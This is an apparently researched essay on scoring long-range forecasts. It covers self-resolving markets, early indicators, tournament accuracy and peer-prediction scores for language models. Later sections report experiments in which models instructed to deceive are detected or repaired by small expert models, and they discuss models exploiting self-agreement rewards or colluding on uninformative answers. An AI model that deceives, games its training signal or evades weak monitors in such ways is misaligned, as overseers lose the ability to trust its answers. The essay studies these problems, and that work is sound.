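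The self-resolving markets' final prices were typically 11 percentage points from the truth, compared with 18 for the ordinary markets. That advantage comes from one round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% and the true share was 28%. Without that round, the typical error was about 12 points for both kinds of market. Four of the six participants could later explain how the two payments differed. One of them said it wasn't clear what else to do in a self-resolving market except bet on the evidence.

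The experiment shows that the price in such a market can track the facts when no trader has a reason to mislead the others and everyone gets new evidence each minute. The instructions may also have helped by describing the closing price as the market's judgment of the probability. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams did not test manipulation, but they warn that the slightest sign of it might make traders stop taking the question at face value.

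A larger study by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), also called *Self-resolving information markets*, again found the two kinds of market about equally accurate. Lehmann objects that very few of the online participants passed the comprehension check. Participants who didn't understand that the markets paid differently had no reason to behave differently. He also describes a 2012 experiment by Slamka and co-authors that compared three self-resolving designs with an ordinary market. The self-resolving markets did slightly worse, but the experiment had only 78 participants, and forecasts on yes-or-no questions were no better than chance, which left little room for a larger difference.

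Forsell and co-authors (2019) ran prediction markets on whether the findings in Many Labs 2, a large psychology replication project, would hold up. The replications took far longer than planned, so the researchers paid traders according to the markets' final prices, and no participant objected. The markets correctly predicted 75% of the results. As Lehmann points out, this is no evidence for self-resolving markets, because the participants thought they were trading in an ordinary market. But the lack of objections suggests that people may accept this kind of settlement as fair when an outcome is late.

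All these studies predate Srinivasan and colleagues' design, and none included the gap it puts between a forecaster and the person who sets her score. Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step.

Some evidence suggests that payments of this general kind can make people gather information. Lehmann describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee on peer betting, in which people bet on what others will choose. Participants had to work out which of two boxes was the right one, and could do an unpaid task to see a marble drawn from that box. The researchers explained the payments in full and did not hint that honesty was the best strategy. People who bet on their peers' choices did more of these tasks than people on flat pay, but fewer than people whose bets were settled by the correct answer.

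## Intermediate questions that resolve before the final outcome

The government won't know the outcome of the vaccination programme until 2036, but it will know by 2028 whether the pilot districts reached their coverage target and by 2029 whether the legislature renewed the funding. It can ask its advisers in 2026 for the probability of each event and score their answers with an ordinary proper scoring rule. Intermediate questions like these resolve soon, and their answers should change beliefs about a later outcome.

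The government can use the answers to learn about the programme, because a successful pilot makes success in 2036 more likely. It can also learn which advisers to trust, because some will have forecast the pilot better than others. An answer can serve one purpose without serving the other. If every adviser gave the pilot a 70% chance, its result changes the outlook for the programme but doesn't separate the advisers. If one adviser gave vaccine prices a 90% chance of falling by 2028 and another gave them 30%, the result is evidence about their skill, even if prices have no bearing on whether the programme succeeds.

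In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. The questions that matter most may take decades to resolve, and it is debatable how closely the questions that resolve quickly are related to them.

### What an early answer is worth

A question's value of information is how much a forecaster expects its answer to improve her forecast of something else. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 10% chance that a serious side effect will force the government to abandon the programme before 2036. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that doctors will report an unusual cluster of illnesses in the first two years. She will raise her 10% forecast to 30% if they do and lower it to 5% if they don't.

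| Situation | Chance | Her forecast of abandonment | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she knows about the cluster | | 10% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090 |
| Doctors report a cluster | 20% | 30% | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210 |
| Doctors report no cluster | 80% | 5% | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |
| Average once she knows | | | 0.2 × 0.210 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.080 |

Learning the final answer would reduce her expected error from 0.090 to zero. Learning about the cluster reduces it by 0.010, so the indicator provides 11% of the reduction that the final answer would.

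To be consistent, the adviser's two later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current forecast of 10%, as they do here (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%). If she expects to raise her forecast whatever she learns, her current forecast should already be higher.

The improvement of 0.010 is also the average squared change in her forecast, 0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05². A valuable indicator therefore has to be reasonably likely and has to change the forecast. An event that would raise her estimate to 90% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening is worth only 0.7% as much as knowing the answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly raise estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction but is extremely unlikely. They contrast it with naval skirmishes in the South China Sea, which are much more likely but would barely change those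 estimates.

In the two-signal example, an early result that is right 80% of the time, like an adviser's study, is worth 36% as much as knowing whether the programme will succeed. One that is right only 55% of the time is worth 1%. Adding a second, independent result that is also right 80% of the time raises the total from 36% to 53%, while adding one that repeats the first doesn't change it. For this reason, Karger and colleagues recommend clusters of indicators that are closely related to the long-run outcome but not to one another.

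### Searching for informative questions

According to *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), forecasting researchers have put far more work into finding accurate forecasters than into choosing what to ask them. The study, for the Forecasting Research Institute, looked for early indicators of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram that shows how a forecast of a final outcome would change depending on whether earlier events happened.

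The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the risk and then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would raise their estimate a lot. Most did this for three successive dates. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country will have shut many people out of ordinary life, such as by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

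Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question so that the researchers could pick a shortlist, and about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They estimated the probability of each event and the risk of extinction if it happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value as a share of the value of knowing the final answer. They used the logarithmic score instead of squared error, and with that score the cluster of illnesses would be worth 14% instead of 11%.

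The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting websites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative than the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later questions, the gap was slightly larger but not statistically significant. The most informative popular question was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It was 0.28% as informative as knowing the final outcome, compared with 3.55% for the question about people shut out of ordinary life.

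The comparison favours the interview questions in some respects. The same eight people screened and then rated them, while the researchers chose the popular questions mainly for the number of users they had attracted. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a deliberate search for informative questions should be expected to do better than websites that don't select for them. The screening was also unreliable, since it rejected the highest-rated question overall, which was about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response being ineffectual. The researchers added that question back later.

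Even the better questions were worth little in absolute terms. The interview questions resolving by 2030 averaged about 1.2% of the value of knowing the answer, and the popular ones about 0.12%. The researchers also asked 11 experts who were worried about AI to rate a few questions each. For these experts, questions resolving between 2050 and 2070 were worth 5.9% on average, and those resolving by 2030 were worth 0.63%. They would learn most from the questions that take longest to resolve, which is the trade-off Karger and colleagues described.

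A more basic weakness is that the value of a question is itself a judgment. The researchers relied on people's estimates of how much each event would change the risk of extinction, not on observation, and the estimates varied enormously. One question asks whether the world will still lack a highly capable AI system that reliably does what people want by 2070. Its value was 14.7% of the value of knowing the final outcome according to the experts' ratings, but 0.37% according to the superforecasters'. Each question also had at least one respondent who would learn almost nothing from it, and many of the high averages depended on one respondent's high rating.

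Many respondents at first contradicted themselves in their forecasts. If someone gives an event a 50% chance, and extinction a 4% chance if that event happens, her overall estimate of extinction can't be below 2%. The survey detected such mistakes and prompted people to revise their answers, but it could check only that the numbers were consistent.

### How much the best near-term questions could settle

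In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. As Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. (The definition covered human extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation.)

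Participants proposed events that would change their minds and rated more than 30 of them. The table gives the value of some of these questions to the median member of each group, again as a share of the value of knowing the final answer.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 2.43% | 0% |
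| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| US economic growth has averaged at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% |

The most valuable question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Such a question resolves on schedule, but its answer is another opinion. If all the advisers on a panel used one another as indicators, they would again be predicting each other's reports.

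Participants differed in which questions they found useful, so each person's own best question was worth more than any in the table. Its median value was 5.3% of the value of knowing the answer for the worried group and 9.5% for the sceptics. These figures are probably too high, because the highest of 30 or more rough ratings is likely to be an overestimate.

They also depend on the scoring rule. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the sceptics' figure with someone who puts the risk at 1% and would move to 3.37% after an event with a 20% chance, or to 0.41% without it. Learning whether that event happens is worth about 9% as much as knowing the answer under the logarithmic score, but 1.4% as much under squared error. They chose the logarithmic score because they consider a change from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%. That seems right for catastrophes, but a government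 should know which score was used when someone claims that an indicator is informative.

The researchers also calculated how much the answer to each question would reduce disagreement between the two groups. One of the best questions by this measure was whether testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median worried participant thought this 25% likely, and the median sceptic 1%. The median pair of one worried participant and one sceptic expected the answer to narrow their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points in 2023 to about 21.5 in 2030, or by roughly 5%.

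Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons. The years to 2030 are a small part of the period to 2100, and better questions may exist. Participants may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. For example, when asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture something harmless that technically meets the definition. Arithmetic also limits how much sceptics can expect to change their minds, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever putting it above 1%.

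People may even disagree about whether an indicator signals more risk or less. One question asked about AI causing a series of increasingly deadly disasters. In forecasts that took about ten minutes, the worried group's median estimate of the risk was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. In longer forecasts on a version of the same question, the median was 17% if it happened and still 23% if it didn't. Both reactions make sense, since such disasters would show that AI was dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting. When a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the conditional trees study asked about this, the researchers replied that they were wary of reading much into forecasts from four to six experts.

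These forecasts can also mix up cause and evidence. For example, governments may be more likely to require masks when an epidemic is bad, so a forecast that assumes a mask requirement can reflect the severity of the epidemic as well as the effect of masks. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants treated each event as a sign of what the world was like, so their answers don't show whether they thought the event itself would raise or lower the risk.

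### Whether a good short-term record earns trust about the long term

Near-term events that can't settle a disagreement directly might still show whose judgment deserves weight. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 partly tested this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion.

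By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. The two groups were wrong about different things, but both underestimated AI.

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
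|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. On that result alone, a government that had trusted the two groups equally would have reason to give the experts' view of AI progress 79% of the weight. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this greatly overstates the evidence, because all four came from the same surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected. They are closer to one test than to four.

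The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, but the experts' forecast was nearly twice as high as the superforecasters'. A government deciding whom to trust therefore has to judge which questions resemble the one it cares about, because the scores don't measure that.

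The main finding, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, is that the correlations between individual participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Giving more weight to the accurate participants would therefore probably have changed the panel's estimate of those risks very little. Higher intersubjective accuracy, by contrast, had been associated with much lower estimates.

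Short-run skill may still be related to long-run accuracy. The researchers compared short-run accuracy with long-run opinions, because nobody knows yet which opinions are accurate. If good short-run forecasters are also better judges of the next century, the result means only that they disagree with one another about as much as everybody else does. The measure of skill was also noisy, which makes any real correlation look weaker. It used 38 questions, well short of the 100 or so that one forecaster estimated it takes to tell skill from luck.

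Comparing the forecasts with simple formulas raises a different doubt about what the short-run questions measured. Individual forecasters did not beat a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than the typical individual's and perhaps slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. On such questions, an adviser can build an excellent record by expecting next year to look like this year. That record doesn't test whether she can tell when a course of action will change something or when a trend is about to break, and strategic judgments are usually claims of this kind.

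Evidence from longer horizons is sparse and mixed. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study by Fye and co-workers in which 38–39% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did. It also cites Albright's review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, in which about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. McCaslin and colleagues mention more encouraging work by Tetlock and co-authors, in which experts beat simple historical averages on some political questions over 25 years, although they were far less accurate than over two years. Skill can therefore last for decades on some subjects, but we can't tell which ones from a forecaster's two-year record.

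*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) already asked whether people who are well calibrated over short periods are also well calibrated over long ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with more weight for the forecasters who do best, but calls extending this to long-range questions an open problem. When the next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030, researchers will be able to compare accuracy over three years with accuracy over eight, about the horizon of the vaccination programme. They will still have no direct test for 2100.

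Short-term records are most useful for ruling people out. If an adviser repeatedly does worse than a formula on questions in her own field, the government has reason to doubt her forecast for 2036. Doing well is necessary but not sufficient, because the government still has to judge how relevant the questions she got right are to the programme.

### The link that nobody can score in time

An adviser might say that a cluster of illnesses has a 20% chance of appearing by 2028, and that the chance of abandonment would rise to 30% if it appears and fall to 5% if it doesn't. In 2028 the government can score the first forecast but not the other two. By 2036 it can test one of those two against a single outcome, but it can never test the other, because the cluster will either have appeared or not.

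This matters if the government pays advisers for informative indicators, because an adviser could exaggerate how informative an indicator is and nothing that happens by 2028 would reveal it. Suppose the adviser says that the cluster would raise the chance to 50% and its absence would lower it to zero. These figures still average 10%, so they pass any check for consistency, but they make the indicator seem to have 44% of the value of knowing the answer instead of 11%.

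McCaslin and colleagues avoided this by separating the roles. They offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the most valuable questions, but paid other people a fixed fee to rate the questions. A fixed fee removes the reason to exaggerate but doesn't reward care. The researchers also propose checking in 2030 whether the forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. That would identify forecasters who had misjudged their own reactions, but not those who are consistently wrong about the link.

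Karger and colleagues would have teams of skilled forecasters judge the links under reciprocal scoring. The indicator would then be checked against a real outcome, but its connection to 2036 would still depend on agreement among forecasters. Where enough similar programmes have already finished, the government can instead count how often an early success led to a final one. It could also practise on questions that resolve quickly. The institute has run a conditional trees experiment on baseball games, where researchers can check both the indicator and the link within hours.

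The link between an indicator and the final outcome can weaken once people have a reason to aim at the indicator, even if the link was estimated from good records. Suppose that of 100 past programmes, 50 reached their two-year coverage target and 40 of those succeeded, while only 10 of the other 50 did. Advisers and managers then learn that their pay depends on the target. Half of the programmes that would have missed it now reach it by concentrating on people who are easy to vaccinate, which doesn't improve the programmes' long-term prospects. As a result, 75 programmes meet the target, and 45 of them succeed. A programme that reaches its target therefore has a 60% chance of success instead of 80%, and the indicator's value falls from 36% of the value of knowing the final outcome to 12%.

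Rewards for early results can also distort the advice itself. Suppose an adviser has to recommend where the programme should open its first clinics.

| | Cities first | Rural areas first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the 2028 coverage target | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of meeting the 2036 goal | 40% | 60% |
| Expected Brier score for an honest forecast of the 2028 target | 0.09 | 0.24 |

If she earns a bonus when the programme reaches its 2028 target, she does best by recommending cities, even though rural areas offer the better chance of success in 2036. Paying her only for the accuracy of her forecast doesn't solve the problem. The Brier score gives her a reason to forecast honestly for whichever plan the government adopts, but the city plan's early results are easier to predict, so she expects a smaller penalty if the government chooses it. For the same reason, she would prefer a plan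 that was certain to miss the target to one whose early results were hard to predict.

The government can reduce this incentive by having one group of advisers recommend plans and another forecast their early results. It can also choose indicators that the advisers can't easily influence and hold back part of their pay until 2036. None of these measures gives the advisers who recommend the plan a reward in 2028 for being right about 2036.

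## Peer prediction with language models as the respondents

When the advisers are language models, the government can put a question to several of them in separate conversations and repeat it a thousand times, which would be impractical with people. Some peer prediction methods need many tasks, and the models can judge hundreds of programmes in an afternoon. A developer can also train a model on its scores. But peer prediction still needs each respondent to have evidence of its own, and models trained on much the same text may have very little.

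### A reward or only a measurement

A developer can use a peer score as a training reward, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, or only to compare models without changing them.

Under the incentive guarantee, an honest respondent can't gain by changing its reports. This matters only if the score affects those reports, as it can when a model is trained on the score. Calculating a score from a model's answers afterwards doesn't make the model more honest. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, accept that on theory alone their peer scores should work only for models trained on those scores. The theory would also apply to a model that knew about the score and reasoned about how to raise it.

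A measurement can still be useful, but experiments have to show that it is. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic to rank one another's anonymous answers, then combined the rankings. On one set of questions, the best way of combining them gave an average correlation of 0.37 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.31 for the best single model. The combined rankings were closest to the human ones in mathematics and less close in creative writing. The method doesn't reward models for ranking honestly, so the result might not hold for models with a reason to rank dishonestly.

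### Where training on agreement leads

A person on a panel can think about what the others will do, but training a language model involves no such reasoning. The developer samples several answers from the model, scores them, makes the better-scoring ones slightly more likely, and repeats. The process settles where no small change raises the score, which can be at an uninformative equilibrium as well as a truthful one. Proving that honesty is an equilibrium therefore doesn't show that training will reach it.

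Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, study this problem for simple learning rules. They show that respondents may not learn to report truthfully even if their learning rule has "no regret", meaning that in the long run it does about as well as the best fixed strategy would have done. They also prove that under correlated agreement, some rules that depend only on accumulated rewards do converge to truthful reports. This is encouraging, but training a large language model is much more complicated than the rules they analysed.

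The simplest way to train a model without correct answers is to sample several of its answers to each problem, treat the most common one as correct and reward the answers that match it. This is output agreement with the model as its own partner, and it has the same weakness, since a model that answered "0" to every problem would always get the full reward.

Even without such a collapse, this training only reinforces the answers a model already tends to give. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and the developer samples three answers. If all three agree, they get the same reward and the model doesn't change. If they split two to one, the majority is right 60% of the time, so training pushes the model towards the right answer until it always gives it. A model that starts at 40% becomes certain of the wrong answer by the same process. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026),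 in *Co-RL*, show that 50% is a tipping point whenever the number of samples is odd. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result for questions with many possible answers, where the model becomes certain of whichever answer it favoured at the start. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, such training can improve a model at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own majority. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that rewards a model generated for itself improved its answers to new problems only if its earlier training had covered the subject well.

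Yang and colleagues replaced the model's own majority answer with another model's. Their method raised average scores on seven benchmarks by 3.0% to 7.9% without using any correct answers, and it stayed stable where training on self-agreement collapsed. It worked better with models from different families, which shared fewer errors at the start and kept disagreeing about more problems during training. But the other model can also be wrong. If one model is right 70% of the time on a question and the other 40%, the weaker model is pulled towards the right answer and the stronger one away from it.

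### Scoring one model's answer by how well it predicts another's

Qiu and colleagues use a more careful score, which they adapted from Schoenebeck and Yu's method for three people. Each round involves three models:

- The source is the model whose answer the round scores.
- The target is another model that answered the same question.
- The expert predicts the target's answer, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it.

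The source's score is

ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

where both probabilities come from the expert. Every participant takes a turn as source with every other participant as target.

Suppose the expert's predictions match the probabilities in the two-signal example. It first gives the target a 50% chance of answering "favourable", then raises this to 68% if the source answers "favourable". The source then scores ln(0.68 ÷ 0.5), or +0.31, if the target also answers "favourable", and ln(0.32 ÷ 0.5), or −0.45, if it doesn't. A source with a favourable study has an expected score of +0.07 for reporting it honestly and −0.21 for misreporting it. An answer that doesn't change the expert's prediction scores zero, so if the target always answers "0", the source scores zero once the expert has learned the pattern.

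To help the expert detect such patterns, the researchers first show it three earlier questions with answers from two students, "Alice" (the source) and "Bob" (the target). They then show it the new question and Alice's answer, and calculate the probability it assigns to Bob's exact answer. They repeat this without Alice's answers, and the score is the difference between the two results. The answers are typically 300 to 1,000 words long and include the reasoning, so most of the score comes from the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

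### What the two theorems assume

The first theorem assumes that the participants and experts share a prior about one another's private answers. It also assumes that the experts earn a logarithmic score for their predictions, so they have a reason to report their real probabilities. Under these conditions honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward on average. An honest source's expected reward is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, and transforming the answers can't increase it.

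This is a strong result, but it allows ties. As with other payments based on mutual information, models that all swapped "favourable" and "unfavourable" would earn as much as honest ones. The proof also covers only strategies that transform a model's private answer. It doesn't cover models that base their answers on something else they can all see, such as the length of the proposal, which could earn them 0.69 each instead of 0.07. The proof also assumes that the expert adjusts to the models' strategy. If the expert keeps assuming they are honest, two models that always say "favourable" earn 0.31 every time.

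The second theorem drops the common prior. Participants and experts can have different priors, provided that all the priors are independent draws from the same population. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of experts and the number of participants are both at least

(16 × (I₀ + L₀) ÷ ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀) ÷ ε + |A| ÷ δ)

Here ε is the most a participant could expect to gain by lying, and |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ is an upper bound on how much one participant's answer can change the probability of another's, and L₀ is an upper bound on how far two respondents' probabilities for the same answer can differ. Both are measured on a logarithmic scale.

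If the respondents' priors in the two-signal example range from 20% to 80%, I₀ is 0.45 and L₀ is 0.75. About 760 experts and 760 participants are then enough to keep the gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% probability, though 0.1 is more than an honest source's expected payment. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. But the theorem guarantees little for a panel of four models and one expert, like the one in the main training experiment. Models from a few companies, trained on similar text, also aren't independent draws.

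### Repairing a deceptive model with a tiny expert

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first damaged Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then drew questions from a set of about 37,000, on subjects from law to physics, and put them to four copies of Llama, one of which they had instructed to deceive. A model with only 135 million parameters served as the expert. Finally, they trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

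The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the researchers never used the correct answers in training. Training on a judge model's direct grades of the answers worked less well, even with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

This experiment applied little optimisation pressure, although Qiu and colleagues suggest that the method withstands it. They trained the model on a fixed set of scored answers, so it couldn't try new answers, see how they scored and search for ones that fooled the expert. Also, three of the four participants were honest. The experiment shows that the score could separate honest answers from deceptive ones well enough to produce useful training data, but not where a model would end up if a developer kept training it on fresh scores.

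### Weak experts and deceptive answers

The researchers also used the score purely as a measurement, to tell honest models from copies instructed to deceive. Surprisingly, this worked better with participants that were larger relative to the expert, including those more than 100 times its size. Models that graded answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

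Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone doesn't need a witness, so neither an honest witness nor a lying one changes the juror's prediction much. A weaker juror depends on the witness, so an honest one makes the prediction much better and a lying one makes it much worse. The same trend appeared with participants from three model families, half of them deceptive, and with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

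Results for individual pairings were less consistent. One expert with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model above the deceptive version on 80% of questions. But an expert with 3 billion parameters did so for a 7-billion-parameter model on only 44% of questions, below the 50% expected by chance.

An honest answer can be wrong, so the researchers also measured how closely the scores tracked correctness. They compared peer prediction with direct grading by judges of the same sizes.

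| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction: correlation with correctness | Direct grading: correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The highest correlation for peer prediction, 0.19, came from an expert with 0.5 billion parameters, but the judge with 7 billion did better at 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations tend to be low because each answer is either right or wrong. This reasonably explains the small positive correlations, but not the −0.16 for the largest expert, which tended to score wrong answers above right ones. The researchers recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers and choosing the best. This is sensible, but it brings back the need for some verified answers, and an expert that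 does well on those may do badly on questions nobody can check.

The results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 on general knowledge. The researchers suspect this is because models' priors differ less in scientific subjects. A forecast about a vaccination programme needs some biology, but also judgments about politics and institutions, which look more like the subjects where the score failed.

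Deceptive participants can also outnumber honest ones. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, a participant could still generally raise its own score by switching to honesty alone, even when the other three were deceptive. Training depends on whether switching raises a participant's own score. But identifying the honest model from the scores requires it to outscore the others, which it did not do reliably when the other three were deceptive.

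All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the deception came from models instructed to lie. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, appeared only in a test of whether larger models score higher, which they generally did. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so we can only guess whether the trend extends to them.

### Different models, the same mistakes

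Peer prediction treats one model's answer as a partly independent check on another's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

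A panel of models can therefore carry less information than its size suggests. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to models that judged how pairs of sentences were related. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to models, including some of the leading ones of 2026, that chose the better of two responses.

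| Panel | Models | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: those six and the five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

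Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Adding weaker models to a panel makes it more independent but not necessarily more accurate. The three leading models in the table reached 93.3% by majority vote, while the mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5%.

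The problem also appears on specialist questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions. This figure overstates how dependent the models are, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an unexpected failure makes everyone's forecast too high at once. By the same measure, the errors of two honest advisers in the two-signal example would have a correlation of 0.64, even though their studies are independent. The figures in the table don't have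 this problem, because they are based only on whether each judge was right or wrong.

Shared training data is one likely cause, though Spiro also mentions similar designs and similar training on human feedback. The data can act as a shared cue. Suppose many newspaper articles repeat a false claim that programmes like this one nearly always succeed. Models from different companies were trained on those articles, so they all lean towards predicting success, and their answers predict one another's. A peer score rewards this agreement even if it compares answers across programmes, just as it does with advisers who have all read the same pilot study.

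Qiu and colleagues' formula offers some protection against errors that all the participants share, because it rewards only information the expert couldn't already predict. If the expert has learned the same false claim, it can predict the target's mistake without the source, so the source earns little for repeating it. But a weak expert may not have learned the claim, in which case the source earns the full reward. A small expert's limited knowledge, which helps it expose liars, may therefore make it worse at discounting shared errors.

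Agreement between models can still help identify correct answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used the consensus of several models to choose among candidate answers to reasoning problems. Choosing by consensus worked better than having a single model check the answers on all seven benchmarks. On one mathematics competition, the consensus choice was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 30.0% for the single checker. Such competitions have hundreds of possible wrong answers, so models that make different mistakes rarely agree on the same one. They are more likely to do so on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong options, often including a tempting one.

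### Training on mutual predictability

A related method compares one model's answers to different questions instead of different models' answers to the same one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, begin with a set of unlabelled statements, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and look for the set of true-or-false labels that fits together best. They score a set of labels by

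α × Σ ln P(label i, given statement i and all the other labelled statements) − the number of contradictions

where the probabilities come from the model itself and α is an adjustable weight. The first part is high if the model can infer each label from the rest, which suggests that they all express one concept it already understands. The second part penalises labels that can't all be right, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct. The search starts from a few random labels, then adds or changes one at a time, usually keeping the changes that raise the score. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it has found.

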